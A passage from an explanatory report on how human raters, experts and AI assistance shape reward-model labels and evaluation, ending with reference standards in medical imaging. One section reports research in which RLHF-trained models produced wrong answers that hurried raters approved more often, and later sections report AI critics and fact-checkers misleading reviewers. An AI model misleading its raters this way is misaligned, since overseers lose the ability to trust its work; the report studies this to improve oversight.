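| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Lay users wanted as much dietary information as dietitians did, but they wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe. A dietitian wanted the model to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, whereas a lay user wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. An answer could meet the lay user's criterion even if the cereal was a poor choice. After reading an answer that recommended paleo dieting and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a rule against both. A lay user asked for more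 explanation of which diets help people lose weight and which help build muscle.

The groups were small, and the dietitians also cared about clarity. After seeing the answers, they wrote more criteria about ease of understanding than the lay users did, perhaps because they had taken clarity for granted until they read answers that lacked it.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually get their scores from choices like these through the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write as

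P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. During training, the scores shift until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters choose between a correct answer and a wrong one that is better written. Correctness is worth 2 points and the better style is worth 1. Experts recognize both in full, so the correct answer leads by 1 point and they choose it 73% of the time. Lay raters who perceive only a quarter of the correctness give it 0.5 points, so the correct answer trails by 0.5 and they choose it 38% of the time.

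Random mistakes have a milder effect. If the experts click the wrong button in 20% of comparisons, they choose the correct answer 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64% of the time. The reward model then estimates a lead of 0.57 points instead of 1. The correct answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the clicks are wrong.

The difference matters most when developers collect more labels. The table gives the chance that the correct answer wins.

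| | One rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Experts with 20% wrong clicks | 64% | 83% | Over 99% |
| Lay raters | 38% | 20% | Under 1% |

Collecting more labels averages out the experts' occasional mistakes, but it only makes the lay raters' wrong ranking more certain. In a mixed pool, experts would have to supply about 35% of the labels for the correct answer to rank higher.

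The numbers in this example are invented. If both answers are equally well written, the same lay raters choose the correct one 62% of the time, so collecting more labels helps identify it. The ranking reverses only when the raters perceive too little of the difference in correctness to outweigh the other answer's better style, which in this example means less than half of it.

Real inconsistency may not be random either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotators answer without having a real opinion, and that others form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency leaned in one direction. Some verdicts would have changed even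 if it were random, because removing annotators leaves fewer votes per prompt.

Annotators can also each be consistent but interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. The same could be true of "better overall" in the dietetics study, where a dietitian may have pictured a client, while a lay user probably thought of their own needs.

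### Confidence, lists and jargon

The worked example adds the effects of style and correctness separately, but in practice style can also change how correct an answer seems. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now several generations old. They told the models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowd workers who checked the answers. They asked the workers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves.

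| Answers | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, authors | Crowd workers' highest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column treats every error the workers flagged as real. The workers flagged the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the authors found nearly twice as many errors in those answers as in the cautious ones. This comparison is rough because the authors checked fewer answers than the workers did and were careful readers, not specialists in the topics. The workers also tended to give more assertive-sounding answers higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

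Workers who checked an answer for specific errors before rating it gave overall scores that matched those errors somewhat more closely than the scores from workers who gave only an overall rating.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Structured answers may also have been better in other ways, so these figures don't prove that annotators preferred the formatting itself.

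To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair. Reward models trained on the Skywork data mostly matched people's preferences on structure. On jargon and vagueness, they differed from the human majority in more than half of the pairs, usually by scoring the vaguer or more jargon-filled answer higher. Reward models can therefore turn a slight tendency in the labels into a strong preference that the raters don't share. Expert labels would not prevent this if the answers the experts chose also happened to contain more jargon.

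### Votes from researchers

SciArena is a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers for its first phase, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. Two models answer each question using the same retrieved papers, and the researcher votes for the better answer. The paper reports 20,832 votes.

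A second researcher from a closely related field judged 400 of these comparisons and agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who repeated their judgments after at least two weeks agreed with themselves 94% of the time. Three of the authors checked 150 votes from the wider research community. They couldn't judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject, and they considered 9% of the rest wrong.

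Zhao and colleagues added features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model to measure how each one affected votes. They compared the results with those from Search Arena, where general users vote on answers that cite web sources. A positive coefficient means the feature made people more likely to choose an answer.

| | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| More citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
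| Citations that support the answer | 0.155 | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict it | −0.154 | 0.27 |

Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones, while the researchers who voted on SciArena marked answers down for them. One possible explanation is that the researchers recognized the cited papers or checked them. But the two platforms had different questions and models, and SciArena removed most formatting before voting, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

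The smaller effects are also uncertain. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, accounting for differences in content and source variety. They found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations, provided these came from a wider range of papers. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' votes. Two of the four LLM judges they tested, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers, so replacing the researchers with these models would introduce a length bias that the researchers hardly show.

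In Zhao and colleagues' test, the best LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time. That is close to GPT-4's agreement with the dietitians, though newer judges may do better.

None of these studies measures how expert labels affect a reward model. Zhao and colleagues used the votes to rank models and test LLM judges, and the dietetics and mental health study didn't train a model on its choices either. A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one with expert labels and one with lay labels, and score both against the choices of specialists who hadn't supplied any of the training labels. The expert and lay annotators would need the same time, pay and instructions, which the raters in most of the translation studies didn't have.

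### When lay users should decide

Experts are not the best judges of everything that makes an answer good. Coyne argues that only some judgments need qualified raters, and bases this argument on three roles that an annotator can have. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's preferences to more cases than the developer has time to judge. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't know about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they help decide how the model should behave because they represent the people it affects. The table applies the roles to some of Coyne's examples.

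| Question | Role | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about community standards | A representative sample of the community |
| Should the model take a side on a political controversy? | Authority | A random, representative sample of the public |
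| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | People who share the developer's preferences |

The roles also call for different quality checks. Developers can reasonably drop raters who often disagree with the others about dosages, but dropping raters who disagree about what is offensive would remove the minority views that the sample was supposed to include.

It is harder to say who should judge clarity. Lay people can show directly whether they understand an answer, while a dietitian has to guess. Asking lay raters to explain in their own words what the answer recommends would be a better test than asking whether they found it clear, because a reader can misunderstand an answer and still like it. But the psychologist who worried about readers with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew on knowledge that most lay raters lack. For an answer aimed at such readers, the best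 raters would probably be people with the disorder, together with someone who treats it.

Expertise doesn't always settle which answer is better. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 programmers with computer science degrees compare pairs of working programs that differed in style, such as in the number of explanatory comments. In one published example, one programmer strongly preferred the heavily commented version, while two others preferred the one with few comments. All three were qualified and none was wrong, so a majority label would record a difference in taste as a fact about programming.

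Splitting a judgment into dimensions doesn't settle which answer is better when the dimensions conflict, as when the clearer answer has the wrong dosage. Coyne doesn't propose fixed weights and treats choosing them as another question for one of the three roles. For health advice, it would be sensible to have experts reject unsafe or incorrect answers first, then let lay users choose among the rest. In the worked example, the lay raters would then never see the well-written wrong answer, so their preference for good style would do no harm.

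## Training a model on ratings from people short of time

A model trained on people's ratings may learn to produce errors that raters are less likely to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect by having people judge a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters approved more wrong answers after training, but critics later found faults in the training setup that may explain much of the result.

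### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways of scoring an answer:

- Correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- The human rating is the verdict of one person with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human rating, because nobody can rate every answer a model produces during training.

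Training directly raises only the training reward. If that reward doesn't penalize the errors that human raters miss, human ratings can rise too, even if correctness doesn't.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The code task used APPS, a set of programming problems with 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for code, both small even for 2024.

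Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards for the reading task. One was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other was a task-specific reward model trained on judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, made by people with no time limit. For the coding task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

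The hurried raters therefore only judged the results and supplied none of the training data. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the coding task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All the raters had passed a trial round. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

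### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong-answer approval rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's true error rate hardly changed in any of the three cases, but a developer relying on these raters would have seen the measured rate fall by 6 to 14 points. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

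If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the points of approval gained from wrong answers would be

(rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2.

For code, this gives about 14.3 points, which is the whole gain. For reading with the task-specific reward, it gives 10.8 points. This is more than the total gain of 6.0 because raters also approved fewer correct answers than before.

In general, the misleading answers looked sound on the points a hurried rater was likely to check.

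Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the coding task afterwards (558 seconds against 540), so the rise in the wrong-answer approval rate was not simply due to less effort. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training, so the rise was not caused by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was at least partly responsible.

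### A model that could not see the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found from the published code that the reading task was close to impossible during training. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the questions. Neither reward model was given any of the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

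They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general reward. They gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. With the new model and prompts but the old restrictions on the passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or its prompts.

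Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so their results can't show how often raters would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think the faults inflated the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied in the original forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They said that flawed rewards were part of the design and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. They added that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

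The argument about the reward model is partly reasonable, although the human raters did have the passage for three minutes. A rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. A model that can't find the right answer can only improve its score by arguing more persuasively. The original paper called its training practices standard and didn't mention either restriction, so readers couldn't take them into account.

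The code result is less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that the setup cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the code reward was simulated, so the result shows what happens when a model trains on two easy tests. Training on real raters' verdicts may have a different effect.

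### Competent raters without enough time

None of this measures the effect of expertise. The reading questions needed no specialist knowledge, since the answers were in the passage, but most people would take about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The programmers knew the language and could run the code. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability. The raters' errors are better evidence about the effect of haste, though a comparison group with unlimited time would have strengthened that evidence.

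More time does not always solve the problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

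### CriticGPT

In 2022, OpenAI reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's criticisms. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them, then rated critiques written by models. Knowing the bugs made it easier to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

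On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. The models also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI said that assisted reviewers outperformed unassisted ones 60% of the time, and that it was starting to build similar critics into its labeling process.

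McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who rechecked the answer with its critique rated it substantially lower 24% of the time. Contractors who rechecked flawless answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Part of the gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Some contractors may also have deferred to the critique, and adjudicators who read an LLM judge's comments face the same risk.

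McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic that makes the same mistake repeatedly could introduce a new bias into the labels. They say the ideal test would compare models trained with and without assisted raters, but they didn't run it because of the cost.

### When help misleads the rater

How much AI help improves a rater's judgment depends on what the rater sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people recruited on Prolific fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking. An AI fact-checker that searched the web matched that standard 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual Prolific raters and 80.6% for the Prolific raters' majority verdict.

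The AI was much less accurate on 280 sentences for which its repeated attempts often disagreed. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the raters' majority was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output to see which helped most on the 280 sentences. This table shows individual raters' accuracy for three of the ten groups. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the others in its row.

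| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Quotations and search results helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong, so the overall gain was not statistically significant. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent raters from being misled. A bonus equal to the hourly rate for raters who got at least 80% right did not prevent it either, which suggests the problem was more than a lack of effort.

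The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with several raters per sentence, who saw quotations and search results. This figure may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff for handing sentences to people using the same data on which they measured accuracy. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer gave a significant advantage. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate than having no help.

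AI explanations can also help people notice mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanation got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people without explanations got 27.5% right and people with them got 47.5%, still less than half. LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can check an explanation against the question. Someone checking a factual claim may have to search elsewhere, which could explain why reasoning misled the fact-checkers more.

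### Debate and checks by experts

Another approach is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

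Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters two opposing arguments. These raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly less than the group without help. The arguments ran for only one round, came from a model not trained to argue both sides, and gave raters twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so some raters may have ignored it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared more elaborate forms of assistance with letting people consult a strong model, and found no overall advantage in either of its two human studies. Consulting a strong model is a harder baseline to beat than having no assistance or consulting an AI told to defend an answer that may be wrong, because a strong model usually gives good advice.

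Experts can overlook an AI's mistakes too. For *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an LLM judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors where the judge wrongly reported something, but only 40% where it wrongly reported nothing. They also didn't always act on the errors they recognized. They revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct assessment (17%), so revisions would be a poor measure of whether they had noticed the AI's mistakes.

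## Reference standards for eye photographs and chest X-rays

Medical imaging researchers dealt with experts' oversights years before raters began checking chatbots. Researchers train software to read eye photographs or X-rays using doctors' readings, then score it against other doctors' readings, but doctors often disagree about the same image. Studies of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, reported kappas of 0.40 to 0.65 between graders. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites kappas of 0.24 to 0.63 for chest X-rays, depending on the condition. Pathologists also disagree about tissue slides.

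Researchers responded by having several doctors read each image. The labels then depend on how they combine the readings.

### What a majority of retina specialists missed

Google had earlier trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy and scored it against the majority vote of several ophthalmologists. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested whether a majority vote was good enough. They used photographs from the EyePACS screening network and a five-grade scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Moderate is the usual threshold for referring a patient.

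Three retina specialists, all ophthalmologists with further training in the retina, first graded every photograph independently. If they all gave the same grade, it stood. They reviewed the rest together, partly online in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed. Three general ophthalmologists, all board-certified in the US, graded the same photographs without discussion.

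This table shows how well each reader or vote detected moderate or worse disease, with the specialists' consensus as the reference standard.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

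The consensus grades showed moderate or worse disease in 210 of 1,813 usable photographs. Before discussion, the specialists' majority grades had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 graded as free of retinopathy. Overall, discussion raised the majority grade for 97 photographs and lowered it for 16.

Specialization made little difference to individual readers' performance. Two of the three specialists were no more sensitive than the ophthalmologists, even though the specialists had the advantage of helping to determine the consensus with their own grades.

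A retina specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common reason, in 69 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Ophthalmologists know what a microaneurysm looks like, so these were presumably oversights. In 39 cases the disagreement was about whether a mark was real or an artifact, such as a speck of dust on the lens, and in 30 it was about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage.

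Other disagreements were about definitions. The specialists found that the official scale was unclear about, for example, whether numerous hemorrhages in a photograph centered on the macula meant moderate or severe disease. They worked out more precise rules as they went and said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. When grading macular edema, a swelling in the center of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits up to twice as far from the center as the agreed rule allowed. They corrected this during adjudication, and Krause and colleagues left the specialists' independent edema grades out of the analysis.

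### When a majority vote helps

If three readers work independently and each has sensitivity s, then

sensitivity of the majority = 3s² − 2s³,

sensitivity if any one flag is enough = 1 − (1 − s)³.

The same formulas give the false alarm rates if s instead stands for the share of correct items each reader wrongly flags. Suppose three readers check 1,000 items, of which 100 contain an error, and each wrongly flags 5% of the correct items.

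| | Errors found, sensitivity 0.6 | Errors found, sensitivity 0.3 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Majority of three | 65 | 22 | 7 |
| Any of three | 94 | 66 | 128 |

A majority vote removes most false alarms in both cases, but it catches more errors than a single reader only if each reader catches more than half of them. Accepting a flag from any one reader triples the number of false alarms, and at a sensitivity of 0.3 about two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

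The eye doctors' sensitivities were well above one half, so majority voting helped them. If readers erred independently, their individual sensitivities would give a majority-vote sensitivity of 86.7% for the specialists and 84.9% for the ophthalmologists. The actual figures were 88.1% and 83.8%. The ophthalmologists are the fairer test of independence because they did not help set the reference standard. Their majority vote did slightly worse than predicted, as one would expect if some photographs are difficult for everyone.

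Raters who check chatbot answers can find far less than half of the errors. The first-pass annotators in Cecil and Freedman's medical dataset found 21%. A majority vote of three such annotators, working independently, would find about 11%.

Adjudication is meant to combine the benefits of both rules. Any one reader can flag an item for discussion, and the other readers can then reject the flag if it is a false alarm.

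### A small adjudicated set for tuning

Krause and colleagues say that adjudication takes "significant time and resources" but do not give its cost. They could not regrade all of their more than 1.6 million training photographs, so they trained on existing grades from screening centers and ophthalmologists. They adjudicated only another 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the image resolution. The final test used a separate set of 1,813 photographs.

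They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. These are the results for moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | Earlier model | Earlier model, higher resolution | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
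| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The choice of reference standard mattered more for mild disease. Higher resolution raised the AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus, but by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote. A microaneurysm covers a pixel or less in an image 299 pixels wide but about seven pixels in one 779 pixels wide. The majority had graded 58 photographs with mild disease as healthy, so a model that correctly detected microaneurysms would often have been marked wrong. A team that relied on the vote could have concluded that higher resolution was hardly worth the extra computation.

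The adjudicated tuning set's own contribution is less clear, because the final model also had more training photographs and a newer architecture, and Krause and colleagues did not tune a second version on majority grades for comparison. They also did not test adjudicated training labels. Their results are stronger evidence that adjudicated labels are useful for measuring progress than that they cause it.

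### Images that nobody disputed

Reviewing only disputed images saves a lot of work, and graders disagree more often when there is disease. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists in Poland graded photographs from 335 screening visits. All three agreed on both eyes of 110 patients, 98% of whom had no retinopathy. Of the 36 patients with more than mild disease, only two had undisputed grades.

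Even so, readers can all overlook the same thing. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, measured how much this matters. They compared a Google algorithm's grades for 25,326 photographs with those of 13 graders from Thailand's national screening program, a mix of ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. When the algorithm and the grader disagreed about whether a photograph showed moderate or worse disease, two retina specialists adjudicated. The specialists graded independently, then took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the image three times, a senior specialist decided alone.

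The specialists also adjudicated a random sample of 1,250 photographs on which the algorithm and the grader had agreed, and confirmed the shared verdict in 96.2% of them. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then estimated what the results would have been if the specialists had reviewed every photograph.

| | Sensitivity, as first measured | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, as first measured | Specificity, corrected |
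|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai graders | 73% | 61% | 98% | 96% |
| Algorithm | 97% | 86% | 96% | 93% |

An error rate of 3.8% among the undisputed photographs had a large effect because there were many of these photographs and few patients were ill. The graders and the algorithm had both looked more accurate than they were, since cases that both missed were not counted as errors. The correction may go slightly too far, because the specialists tended to call ambiguous photographs diseased.

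### Chest X-ray labels taken from reports

The labels in the largest chest X-ray collections came from reports radiologists had already written, which avoided the cost of new readings. According to *Structured dataset documentation* (2021), CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program with hand-written rules searched the reports and labeled each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain.

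Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) explain in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that such programs make mistakes with negation ("no sign of pneumonia") and hedged wording, and that radiologists who review the images frequently disagree with the labels. Better software would solve only part of the problem. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that radiologists tend to report what matters for the patient's current care and may leave out minor findings that they can see. For example, a report on a suspected pneumonia might not mention a healed rib fracture. Even a program that read the report without error would then label the X-ray as having no fracture.

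Several groups therefore had radiologists read the test images again. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* used the majority vote of three specialists in heart and lung imaging as the reference standard for 420 images. Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko (2019) used the majority vote of five annotators, picked at random from eight, for the 500 CheXpert test images in *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)*.

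Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, combined cheap labels for training with adjudicated ones for testing. They looked for four findings: fractures, nodules or masses, airspace opacities (cloudy areas in the lung) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). As Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, describe, a language-processing model labeled over 560,000 training images from their reports, and radiologists looked at about 37,000 others. The documentation for Google Cloud's *NIH Chest X-ray dataset* sets out the procedure for the test images:

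1. Three radiologists, drawn at random for each image from a pool of 11, read it independently. All were board-certified in the US. They knew only the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray.
2. If all three agreed, the label was final.
3. Otherwise the image went back to them with everyone's earlier labels and notes, without names. This continued until they agreed, for up to five rounds.
4. If they still disagreed, the majority vote decided.

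The tuning images went through the same process, but their pool of 13 readers included residents. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019), reports that consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after adjudication. Showing readers each other's labels and repeatedly asking them to reconsider tends to raise agreement, so the increase does not show that the labels became more accurate.

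Majkowska and colleagues had four other radiologists read the test images for comparison. These radiologists found about 79% of pneumothoraxes in a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health but only 52% in images from a hospital network in India. Steiner and Shetty think the Indian cases were harder. Researchers therefore can't measure a reader's sensitivity on one dataset and apply it to another.

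### Two panels reading the same X-rays

One way to test a consensus is to ask a second panel. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, divided nine board-certified radiologists into groups of four and five. Three from each group read each of 1,100 chest X-rays independently, then discussed their disagreements online for up to two rounds, without contact between the groups. The discussions settled 88% of disagreements, and a majority vote decided the rest. Voting alone takes three readings per image from each panel, while this procedure takes up to nine.

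The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two single readers, one from each group, and between the two panels under three ways of combining readings.

| | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader's flag | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
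| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are hard to spot but easy to confirm. Once one reader pointed out a broken rib, the others generally accepted it, so counting a fracture whenever any reader flagged one worked about as well as a discussion and needed a third of the readings. With airspace opacities, readers mostly saw the same shadow but disagreed about what it was. Counting any reader's flag then meant accepting the most unusual interpretation, and panels using this rule agreed with each other no better than two individual readers did.

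The readers disagreed about how much fluid in the lungs was enough to count. Discussion helped more than voting, but agreement was still low at 0.44, and Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on thresholds in advance. Discussion made the panels agree less about nodules. Readers could answer "hedge", which the analysis counted as a nodule, and one panel did this much more often than the other.

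During discussion, a senior or forceful reader can also sway the others. This could have happened with the retina specialists, who met face to face. Both chest X-ray studies hid the readers' identities, and Duggan and colleagues also changed the order in which readers commented in each round. Hiding names removes the influence of rank, but a confidently worded comment may still persuade readers to abandon a correct reading.

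Sometimes the persuasion was justified. In one case, two of three readers had called a heart normal, but the third convinced them otherwise by measuring its width against the width of the chest. In another case, the two panels disagreed about whether there was a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. One of them was wrong, but Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans that could show which. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend correcting image labels with later CT scans, laboratory tests or biopsies whenever patients have had them.

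Some studies use simpler rules to settle disagreements. For *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, two ophthalmologists graded each eye. If they disagreed about the presence of disease, a third graded it and the researchers took the median. This takes little work and prevents one reader from dominating the decision, but the median is wrong if two of the three overlook something.

### Lung nodules without a forced consensus

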